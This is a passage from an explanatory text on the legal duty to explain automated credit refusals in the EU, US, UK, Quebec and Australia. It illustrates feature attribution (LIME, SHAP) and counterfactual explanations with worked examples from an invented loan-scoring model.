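The middle column matters if a lender sends borderline scores to an employee. If the employee really decides the case, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, unless the score was so influential that the SCHUFA judgment applies. The AI Act and the directive can still cover the case, because neither requires the decision to be fully automated.

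Article 86 also requires an explanation of the AI system's "role", which is missing from the graded list. This role is a fact about the whole decision system, not the model. An applicant would learn, for instance, whether the score determined the decision or whether an employee could have overruled it. The "main elements of the decision" should then include the reasons that affected the outcome, which might come from the lender's policy or the employee's judgement.

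Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, list credit scoring among the high-risk uses and read Article 86 as a way to help people exercise other rights, such as contesting the decision. The Act also sets separate duties towards the organisations that use these systems and the authorities that supervise them. The Act might not cover the small loan formula at all. If a manager set all the points by hand, it is doubtful that the formula is an AI system in the legal sense. The case for treating it as one would be stronger if software had derived the points from data on past borrowers.

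Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *The National Law Review* (2026), the EU then adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk duties, so one could argue that it already applies. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, so people will find it hard to use before the rules for high-risk systems apply.

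National rules under the Consumer Credit Directive apply from 20 November 2026. They give consumers the right to an explanation, to put their point of view to the creditor, and to ask it to review both the creditworthiness assessment and the decision. Of the three provisions, this one fits the refused loan applicant best, because it covers the assessment itself and the applicant can ask the lender directly.

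Lawyers disagree about how much the AI Act adds. Under Article 86(3), the new right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide for it. On one reading, it adds little in lending, because the GDPR already covers fully automated decisions and the directive covers consumer credit. On the other, it still adds something, because neither law expressly requires the lender to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision as a whole. The second reading seems better, since "to the extent" suggests that Article 86 excludes only the overlapping part. Some loans, notably mortgages, also fall outside the directive. For a small model, the dispute matters little in practice, because the letter above, with a sentence on whether an employee was involved, would meet most of the requirements of all three provisions.

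### Principal reasons in the United States

In the United States, applicants who are refused credit have been entitled to a statement of specific reasons since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the creditor to state the *principal* reasons, which form part of what lenders call an *adverse action notice*. The creditor cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that its internal standards led to the refusal.

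Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a creditor's notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also states that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. The loan applicant might therefore receive a lawful notice with only two entries, "length of residence" and "number of credit accounts".

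The applicant could learn from these entries which data mattered, and might check the data and find the closed accounts. The applicant would not learn which way each factor counted, what the thresholds are, or that the two factors count only in combination. The notice is still better in one respect than the list KSV1870 sent to its complainant, because it leaves out the features that did not matter in this refusal.

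The commentary does not prescribe a method for picking out the principal reasons. A creditor may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off or with the average among all applicants, or it may use another method that gives similar results. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and the applicant will not know which one the creditor used.

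The CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, tried to clarify how these rules apply to newer models. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that creditors cannot use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Regulation B comes with a sample form that has a checklist of common reasons, and in Circular 2023-03 the CFPB said that a creditor must write its own reason if none of those listed is the real one. For example, a creditor that cut someone's credit limit because of what they had bought would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

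The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The notice requirements in the Act and the regulation did not change, so a creditor with a black-box model must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed the regulator's public statement that it would treat a model's complexity as no defence. A creditor might now take more risks, but it would have to persuade a court that the Act and the regulation mean something different from what the circulars said.

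### The United Kingdom, Quebec and Australia

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It allows organisations to automate significant decisions in more situations than before, as long as they give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. "Information about" a decision could be read to require very little, and British courts do not have to follow *Dun & Bradstreet*. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Alan Turing Institute, is far more demanding. It recommends that organisations explain, among other things, the reasons for a decision in accessible language, the data they used and who is responsible. However, an organisation can depart from this guidance without automatically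 breaking the law.

Quebec's privacy law for private companies comes closer to the graded list. If a company makes a decision exclusively by automated means, it must tell the person so. On request, it must also disclose the personal information it used, the reasons for the decision, and the principal factors and parameters that led to it, and tell the person that they can have the personal information corrected. The person can then present observations to an employee who can review the decision. The word "parameters" is unusually concrete for a statute, and could well cover the loan model's thresholds of 12 months and 4 accounts.

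Australia has chosen a much more modest requirement. From 10 December 2026, organisations that use computer programs to make significant decisions, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them, must say so in their privacy policies and list the kinds of personal information and decisions involved. A loan applicant could learn from such a policy that the lender's program uses the number of credit accounts, but the new duty does not entitle them to an explanation of why the lender refused their application.

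### How accurate a summary must be, and who checks

Most of these rules require plain language, and the European and Quebec provisions tie the explanation to the person's chance to contest the decision. The rules give much less guidance on how far an organisation may simplify. The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" rules out describing a calculation that never took place, and the commentary on Regulation B requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the creditor considered. But every short explanation of a large model leaves things out, and neither text specifies how much may be omitted.

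Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of a recent move and the number of accounts, which mattered equally, but says only "We refused you because you moved recently." This is true, but in the United States it would probably break the rules, because a creditor may not leave out a principal reason. It should also fail in Europe, because it doesn't tell the applicant that the lender used the number of accounts. Now suppose a model combines a thousand features and the lender names the four largest contributions, which together explain only a third of the gap between the score and the cut-off. The legal texts don't make clear whether that summary is faithful or misleading.

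The CFPB came closest to setting an accuracy standard for explanations in a footnote to its 2022 circular. It said that creditors must be able to validate the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. But it did not specify how accurate the explanations must be, and the footnote was withdrawn with the rest of the circular. Sovrano and colleagues tried to fill the gap for the AI Act by translating its articles into technical properties, such as faithfulness to the model and stability under small changes in the data. To compare explanation methods, they had to rate each one on these properties themselves, from 1 to 5. They warn that the scores do not prove legal compliance.

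The judgment in CK's case only partly settled its central question, which was who checks an explanation. The Vienna court's expert had proposed giving CK other people's scores so that she could test the explanation herself, but the Court of Justice did not adopt this proposal. Under its judgment, if a company claims that the underlying information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to an authority or court. If the company makes no such claim and sends a clear, confident but wrong explanation, nobody examines it unless the recipient complains. CK had reason to complain because the explanation described her as a good credit risk when a phone company had just turned her away, but she would probably have believed an explanation that described her as a bad risk for the wrong reasons.

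## Explaining by factors: which inputs counted

The refusal letter for the loan applicant was easy to write because the formula has only four features. A lender whose model has a thousand features needs a way to choose which ones to mention. A common way is *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its share in the score. The two best-known attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, work on black-box models because they only require running the model on different data and recording the scores.

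### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a complicated model may behave simply for cases that closely resemble the applicant's. The method has four steps:

1. Create many artificial cases by changing some of the applicant's features.
2. Run the black-box model on each case and record the score.
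3. Give each case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the applicant. The 2016 paper uses exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is a width that the user sets.
4. Pick a small number of features and fit a linear model to the scores, so that the sum of weight × (black-box score − linear model's score)² is as small as possible. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

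To try this on the loan model by hand, hold income and debt share fixed and vary only two facts: whether the applicant moved within the last 12 months, and whether they have four or more accounts. This gives four cases. The applicant's own case scores 36 and the other three score 56. Suppose the applicant's case has a weight of 1, each case with one change has a weight of 1/4, and the case with both changes has a weight of 1/16. The best-fitting linear model is then:

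**Score ≈ 68.8 − 16 (if the move was recent) − 16 (if there are four or more accounts)**

This puts the applicant at 36.8, which is close, and it predicts the right outcome in all four cases. But it also implies that a recent move takes 16 points off the score by itself, when it takes off nothing without the accounts. A sum of separate effects cannot represent a penalty that depends on two features together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and telling the user the result.

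The result also depends on the artificial cases and their weights. If all four cases count equally, the two coefficients are −10 instead of −16. If every artificial applicant has 6 to 10 months at the address and 4 to 6 accounts, all of them incur the penalty, so LIME would give both address and accounts a coefficient of zero. The explanation would then include only income and debt share, which were good enough for the loan.

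### SHAP

SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of a *baseline*, a reference person or population, and divides it among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based this division on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among members whose contributions depend on one another.

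A baseline person with an income of 40, a debt share of 25, 60 months at the address and 2 accounts scores 55. The applicant scores 36, so there are 19 points to explain. We can replace the baseline person's features with the applicant's, one at a time. Lowering the income from 40 to 36 always subtracts 4 points, and lowering the debt share from 25 to 20 always adds 5. The order matters for the other two features, time at the address and the number of accounts, which rises from 2 to 5. Changing the first of these has no effect, and changing the second then subtracts 20 points, whichever one comes first.

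SHAP averages over all possible orders. Four features have 24 orders, and the address comes before the accounts in half of them, so each of the two features gets −10. The general formula is:

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]**

Here φᵢ is the value for feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. An exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 4! is 24. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the address, the second bracket is −20 if S contains the accounts and 0 otherwise. The four sets that contain the accounts have shares of 2/24, 2/24, 2/24 and 6/24, which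 add up to one half, so the value for the address is half of −20, or −10.

The values always sum to the applicant's score minus the baseline score. Here, every order of replacements leads from 55 to 36, so the values sum to −4 + 5 − 10 − 10 = −19. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*, and the LIME calculation above lacks it because it ended at 36.8 instead of 36. They proved that only one set of values combines local accuracy with two other properties: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger or leaves it the same.

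Exact calculation requires much more computation as the number of features grows. The loan model has 16 combinations of applicant and baseline features, but a model with twenty features would have more than a million. Software therefore often uses a sample of the combinations. For models built from decision trees, however, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a faster method gives exact values.

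### Another baseline, another list of reasons

Nothing in the proof determines who the baseline person should be. The table shows what happens if only that person's address and accounts change:

| Baseline person | Income | Debt share | Address | Accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months, 2 accounts | −4 | +5 | −10 | −10 | −19 |
| 60 months, 5 accounts | −4 | +5 | −20 | 0 | −19 |
| 8 months, 2 accounts | −4 | +5 | 0 | −20 | −19 |

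The applicant, the formula and the total are the same in all three rows, but the main reason for the refusal is different each time. All three baseline people would have got the loan.

If the baseline were all zeros, the applicant would be compared with someone who has no income, debts or accounts and moved in today, and whose score is 40. Income would then get +36, debt share −20, accounts −20 and address 0, making the applicant's debts look like a main reason for the refusal. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that this kind of data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

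Analysts often compare the applicant with many people and average the results. If half of those people resemble the first row of the table and half resemble the second, the address gets −15 and the accounts get −5. Averaging can also hide a feature's influence. If the applicant's income gets +6 in a comparison with someone who earns 30 and −6 in a comparison with someone who earns 42, the average is zero.

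In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) examined a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had an average value of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest value of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. The average estimated from a sample of 100 comparisons was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15, which was too imprecise to tell whether the hour raised or lowered the prediction.

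The analyst must also choose how to fill in the features that are not in S. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with an invented removals company whose model recommends every man and no woman. All the good lifters in its data are men. SHAP as originally defined fills in missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones. Someone known to be a good lifter must then be a man, so lifting ability gets half of the credit for a recommendation, although the model ignores it. If the analyst instead draws the missing features from all applicants, sex gets all the credit. Anyone checking the company for discrimination would need this second method.

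### What the numbers mean in plain language

With the first baseline, the lender could truthfully write the following:

| SHAP value | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Income −4 | "Your income was 4,000 euros below our reference applicant's, which lowered your score by 4 points." |
| Debt share +5 | "Your debts were lower for your income than our reference applicant's, which raised your score by 5 points." |
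| Address −10, accounts −10 | "Your recent move and your number of accounts together took 20 points off your score." |

"Your recent move took 10 points off" would be a misleading explanation, because the lender never takes 10 points off for anything. The move's effect is either 0 or 20 points, depending on the order in which SHAP replaces the features, and the 10 is the average of the two.

Sarpong and Commey list several claims made in published research that attributions cannot support without strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature with a larger attribution matters more for the underlying phenomenon. The −10 for the address is no evidence that moving house makes people default, or even that recent movers default more often, since the lender may have set the penalty on a hunch.

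Another misreading is that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. Attributions do not reliably predict the effect of other changes either. If the applicant stays at the address for four more months, the score rises by 20 points, twice what the attribution of −10 suggests. If the applicant's income rises to 40, the attribution of −4 suggests a gain of 4 points. But if debt payments stay the same, the gain is 6, because the debt share also falls from 20 to 18.

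Each set of values also applies to only one person. A neighbour with the same figures but three accounts gets 0 for the address against the first baseline, despite having moved just as recently. An employee who has seen "address −10" on several refusals could easily make the mistake of telling this neighbour not to apply. A zero can also mislead. In the second row of the table, the accounts get 0 because the baseline person also has five, yet the applicant would have got the loan with three.

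### From attributions to reason codes

US lenders condense such numbers into *reason codes*, which stand for short phrases such as "length of residence" on the adverse action notice. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff at the bank Wells Fargo did this. The important features are easy to find if each one adds its own points, but difficult to find if features interact, even in a linear model. Their solution, Baseline Shapley, is the calculation in the table above.

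The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average. But that comparison can't be applied to the joint penalty in the loan model, because neither the address nor the number of accounts has points of its own.

To turn the SHAP values into a notice, the lender could drop the features that helped the applicant, rank the rest by how many points each one subtracted, and keep up to four. The notice would read "length of residence, number of credit accounts, income" with the first baseline and "length of residence, income" with the second.

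The second notice is worse, even though the lender's arithmetic is correct, because it omits a principal reason and so gives the applicant no cause to check the number of accounts. Listing "income" is questionable on either notice, because the applicant would have scored 56 without the joint penalty. An applicant who raised their income to 40 in response would score 42 and be refused again.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that a notice should let consumers understand where their application fell short so they can improve it or correct errors. Even the better notice gives them little help because it leaves out the size of each effect and the link between address and accounts.

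A lender can avoid part of the problem by treating related features as one block. Against each of the baselines above, a block containing the address and the accounts gets −20, and the lender could write "recent move combined with number of credit accounts" as a single reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses such blocks but warns that a block doesn't settle which item to name. If revolving credit, such as credit cards, counts against an applicant, the problem could be a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. The paper also points out that values can add up exactly even when the reference group is inappropriate.

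Attributions also cover only the model. Under the CFPB commentary, if an employee reviews an application with a borderline score and refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's assessment. If the lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason. A lender that uses a credit score may also have to send a separate list of up to four factors that lowered the score, or five if recent credit inquiries are among them. That list does not replace the reasons for the refusal, so an applicant may receive one list for the score and another for the refusal.

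### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often attribution methods contradict each other and what practitioners do about it. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy contributed to the denial and one in which it counted against it.

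The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset had seven features about criminal defendants, and the task was to predict whether COMPAS had rated them high or low risk. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods included two that ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on a German credit dataset with 1,000 loan applicants and twenty features, perhaps because more features can be ranked in more ways. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings).

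In a final study, about 25 practitioners and researchers looked at pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite explanation method, or did not know how to decide. Participants thought that most of the pairs disagreed, but this does not show how common disagreement is, because the researchers chose the pairs to vary in agreement.

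More recent work suggests the problem persists. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared overall SHAP and LIME feature rankings for credit risk models. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, and LIME's top feature, outright home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The order matters when a lender lists no more than four reasons for a refusal, although these rankings covered many borrowers and did not explain individual refusals.

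The same method can also give inconsistent explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how repeated runs can explain the same prediction differently if they draw different reference data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that routine choices in preparing the data can change the explanation of a loan rejection.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured the effect of one such decision by sorting one feature, age, into bands while leaving the model unchanged. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45 to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP values changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's values shifted less relative to their size, but were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers repeated the run. Sovrano and colleagues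 also gave LIME their lowest mark for stability, though they drafted their marks with ChatGPT before revising them.

### Does stating the baseline solve the problem?

Sarpong and Commey think that many of these disagreements are only apparent. Each baseline corresponds to a different question, so the values *should* change with the baseline. They consider this a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one. Before concluding that two methods really disagree, an analyst should check that both explain the same output with the same features, compare their baselines and their ways of filling in missing features, and measure the sampling error.

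This defence accounts for much of the disagreement in the loan example. LIME's coefficient for income is 1 because each extra thousand euros adds a point, while SHAP's value is −4 because the applicant earns 4,000 euros less than the baseline person. Both are correct. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) notes that both methods recover the coefficients of a linear model, but that such guarantees exist only for simple models. The age-band study also fits the defence, because it shows that sorting ages into bands amounts to giving SHAP a slightly different person and a slightly different baseline.

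Merrick and Taly propose that the person who wants the explanation first choose which group to compare against. They tested this on a five-feature model of loan defaults, using a high-income borrower whose predicted risk was 28%, above their assumed cut-off for approval. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, recently opened accounts added 10 percentage points to the risk and an address feature added 3, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income added almost nothing. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, credit score and income each added 2 points and the debt ratio added 3. A rejected applicant who wants to know why others got a loan needs the second comparison.

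The defence works well for analysts, who can see the baseline and change it, but much less well for the applicant, who receives a few phrases and does not know which comparison the lender made. A lender that wanted to avoid mentioning the number of accounts could pick a reference person with five of them. Outright deception is also possible. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which a model discriminates against real people while LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations. Both methods run the model on artificial cases that often look unlike any real person, so the model can behave differently on them.

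Even an honest lender with a stated baseline has to decide how to divide the joint penalty. SHAP splits it equally because it gives every order of replacement the same weight. But an applicant who had held five accounts for years and then moved would probably blame the move for all 20 points, so "10 points for the move, 10 for the accounts" would seem wrong to them.

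## Explaining by comparison: what would have changed the outcome

An applicant who blames the move for all 20 points is comparing the refusal with what would have happened at the old address. According to Miller's (2017) *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that drew on more than 250 social science publications, people usually explain things by comparison. They want to know why something happened instead of something else, even if they only ask "why?", and they expect one or two causes rather than a complete list.

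Miller calls the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. In one of the review's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is also a reason to do that. The right answer about the loan also depends on the foil. If the applicant asks why a neighbour with the same income and debts and an equally recent move got the loan, the answer is the number of accounts. If they ask why the lender refused them when it would have approved them before they moved, the answer is the move. The applicant can't get either answer from SHAP's even split of the penalty.

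Comparisons also make explaining easier. Pointing to an animal's six legs is enough to explain why it is a beetle and not a spider, while a full account of what makes it a beetle would also have to cover its eyes and wings. But satisfying explanations aren't always accurate. Miller even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. A lender can't do this when explaining a refusal, because the law requires the actual reasons.

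### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A refused applicant usually wants to know why they were refused rather than approved. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving one to anybody who asks about an automated decision. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand why a decision went against them, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result.

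A computer can find counterfactuals by running the usual training procedure the other way round. In training, it adjusts the model's weights to fit the data. Here it leaves the weights alone and adjusts one person's data, looking for the x′ that minimises:

**λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)**

In this formula, x is the person's real data, x′ the altered data, f the model and y′ the desired score. The function d measures the distance between the real and altered data. The program raises λ, the weight on reaching the desired score, until the model's score for x′ is close enough to y′.

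If we set the loan applicant's desired score at 50, the formula would penalise scores above 50 as well as below it. Twelve months at the address gives 56, so the program could get closer to 50 by also *lowering* the income to 30. It is better to look for the smallest change that produces a different decision, which avoids such absurd answers. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) formulate the problem this way in *Algorithmic Recourse*.

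Four single changes would each have got the applicant the loan:

| Counterfactual | New score | What the applicant might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "If you had lived at your address for 12 months" | 56 | The lender distrusts people who have just moved |
| "If you had 3 credit accounts" | 56 | The lender distrusts people with many accounts |
| "If your income were 50,000 euros" | 50 | The applicant earns too little |
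| "If your debt payments were 6% of your income" | 50 | The applicant owes too much |

All four sentences are true if everything else stays the same, but none of them states the rule. Someone who read all four would still not know that the address and the accounts count only together. Combinations of smaller changes would also change the outcome, such as an income of 43 with a debt share of 13.

### What counts as nearest

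To pick one of the four, the lender has to compare four months with two accounts and 14,000 euros. Comparing the raw numbers doesn't work, because the ranking depends on the unit of time. The change in accounts is the smallest if time is measured in months (2, against 4 for the address), but the change in address is the smallest if time is measured in years, since four months is a third of a year.

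Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies. They use the *median absolute deviation*: take everyone's distance from the median value, and then take the median of those distances. This removes the problem with units, but the answer now depends on who else is in the lender's data. Suppose two lenders use the same formula, but the second has mostly customers who moved recently and whose incomes vary more:

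| Change | Typical variation, lender A | Distance, lender A | Typical variation, lender B | Distance, lender B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 more months | 40 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 fewer accounts | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 more income | 10 | 1.4 | 14 | 1 |
| 14 less debt share | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

Lender A would tell the applicant about the address and lender B about the income, although both would have refused for the same reason.

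Wachter and colleagues ran into the problem of scale. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an unscaled distance, the nearest counterfactual included a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the scaled distance, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose to 34.9.

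Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that scaling by the data is arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income when scaled by one lender's data and $10,000 when scaled by another's, and neither figure reflects how hard it is for the applicant to earn more. They would prefer to measure how much money, time or effort each change would take. But these amounts differ from person to person, and a lender would have to know a great deal about someone's private life to estimate them.

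The lender also has to decide which features may change. Karimi and colleagues separate features that nobody can change, such as race, from features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance. Features in a third group, such as a credit score, change only as a result of something else. People can raise their credit score by saving more, but they cannot set it directly. Time at the address is similar, because the applicant can only wait for it to increase.

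### Advice that works in life

*Recourse* means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual describes a different set of data, and in Karimi and colleagues' words, it tells people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there".

The main difficulty is that features affect one another. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The obvious counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval because $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. The $25,000 raise in the first counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary. In the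 earlier loan example, the income target of 50 is too high for the same reason, since 46 is enough if the applicant's debt payments stay the same.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the *action* that takes the least effort, using a causal model to work out everything that follows from it. They tried this on German credit data, which included a 32-year-old man whom the credit model rated as risky. The ordinary method's proposal was that he be six years older, while theirs was that he wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 people, the ordinary method's proposals took on average 39% more effort with one type of credit model and 65% more with another.

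These percentages depend on how the researchers weighed waiting against borrowing less, and on causal equations they estimated from the same data. Their method's advantage is unsurprising because they had proved that its recommendations are never more burdensome when the causal model is right. Lenders seldom have such a model of their customers' lives, and an applicant who follows advice based on a wrong one could still be refused.

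Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, partly because they also wanted people to check their data. Changing one feature at a time makes sense for that purpose. If the file lists two accounts that the applicant has closed, correcting it does not change their income or address. "You would have got the loan with three accounts" can therefore be a sound prompt to check the file even if it is unreliable as advice.

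Barocas and colleagues describe other ways the advice can fail. Someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their length of employment to zero, which may count against them. A counterfactual also usually omits what must stay the same. Suppose the loan applicant closes two accounts as suggested but also cuts their working hours, so their income falls to 32. Their debt share rises to 22.5, their score is 49.5, and the lender refuses them again. They could also get approved without owing any less, by replacing three of their loans with one large one to bring them down to three accounts, which is presumably not what the lender intended.

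Some models also favour an increase only up to a point. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target is worse off. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a loan applicant is told that a certain income and account balance would be enough. She will naturally assume that a higher income would also be enough, and that the offer will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model, either assumption can be false. In the invented loan model, more income never hurts, so the lender could add "or more" to its sentence.

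### When the lender changes the model

Even during a four-month wait, a lender may retrain its model or move its cut-off. If it raises the cut-off to 60, an applicant who does exactly what the letter suggested will return with a score of 56 and be refused. Barocas and colleagues note that explanations can contribute to such changes, because borrowers who follow them alter the data on which the lender trains its next model.

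One response is to look for counterfactuals that remain valid when the model changes. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), much of this work tries to guarantee validity after retraining. Forel and colleagues (2024), for example, studied models that combine many randomly built decision trees. Retraining such a model on the same data can give a slightly different model, so they treated validity as a probability and looked for changes to the input that would probably work with the new model too.

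To be sure of passing a cut-off of 60, the loan applicant would need 12 months at the address *and* an income of about 39. If the cut-off stays at 50, they will have delayed their application until they earned an extra 3,000 euros that they didn't need in order to pass.

Alternatively, Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a certain time. This seems fairer, since the lender decides when to change its system and the applicant cannot predict the change. The promise would have to cover the cut-off and the lender's policy as well as the model. It would also need further conditions, because no lender will promise a loan to somebody who may have lost their job by then.

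### One counterfactual or several

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a single type of sufficient reason, specific to one person. For the loan applicant, closing two accounts is sufficient but not necessary, since waiting would also work. An applicant told only about closing the accounts could easily think it was the only way to get approved.

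Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals, and recent work has tried to make the list useful. The options need to differ meaningfully from one another. *DCFO* (2025), which explains why a method has flagged something as unusual, accepts a new counterfactual only if it comes from a part of the data that has not yet supplied one. Incomes of 50,000 and 50,100 euros would not count as two options. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for judging counterfactuals beyond checking that they change the outcome. It describes collecting counterfactuals from several methods and discarding any that another matches or beats on every criterion. "Wait four months and earn 4,000 euros more" would be discarded because waiting is enough on its own. The people concerned could then weigh the remaining options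 themselves.

Being given several counterfactuals matters most when someone wants to contest a decision. Lender A's sentence about the address, for example, would not help the applicant find the two closed accounts. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can pick out the single right counterfactual for this purpose, and proposes letting people query the model repeatedly. The loan applicant could try three accounts, then four, then four with a longer stay, and would soon work out the joint penalty. But they would first have to think of asking about accounts, and the paper acknowledges that people may not know which evidence is relevant. It also warns that unlimited queries could endanger privacy.

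Lenders also object to telling applicants what would have changed a decision because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, enough answers will eventually reveal the model, which many companies want to keep secret. But a lender that gives only a few answers can choose which ones. It could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that a different change would qualify them for a cheap one.

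### What a true counterfactual can hide

The best argument for counterfactuals is that people can use them without understanding the model. Wachter and colleagues contrast neural networks that have more than ten million parameters with human working memory, which holds about seven items. An applicant can use "you would have got the loan with three accounts" without knowing what a scorecard or a neural network is. The Court of Justice has also suggested that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result.

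This works well for an applicant who only wants to reapply, if the change is feasible and the lender will honour it. It works much less well for someone who wants to know how the lender normally decides. The sentence about three accounts doesn't show whether five accounts are a problem for everybody, and Günther and colleagues' proofs, discussed in a later section, suggest that this limitation is hard to overcome with complex models. Barocas and colleagues add that counterfactuals favour whatever is easiest to change, whereas a statement of principal reasons may name what counted most heavily against the applicant. Someone who nearly qualified on one feature and failed badly on another might be told only about the first.

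The gap is most serious when using a factor is unlawful. In the law school experiment, the scaled counterfactuals for both Black students in the published examples changed their race to white and raised their exam scores. This showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show that race was irrelevant to the predictions for those students. They also accept that counterfactuals cannot supply the statistical evidence needed to detect bias.

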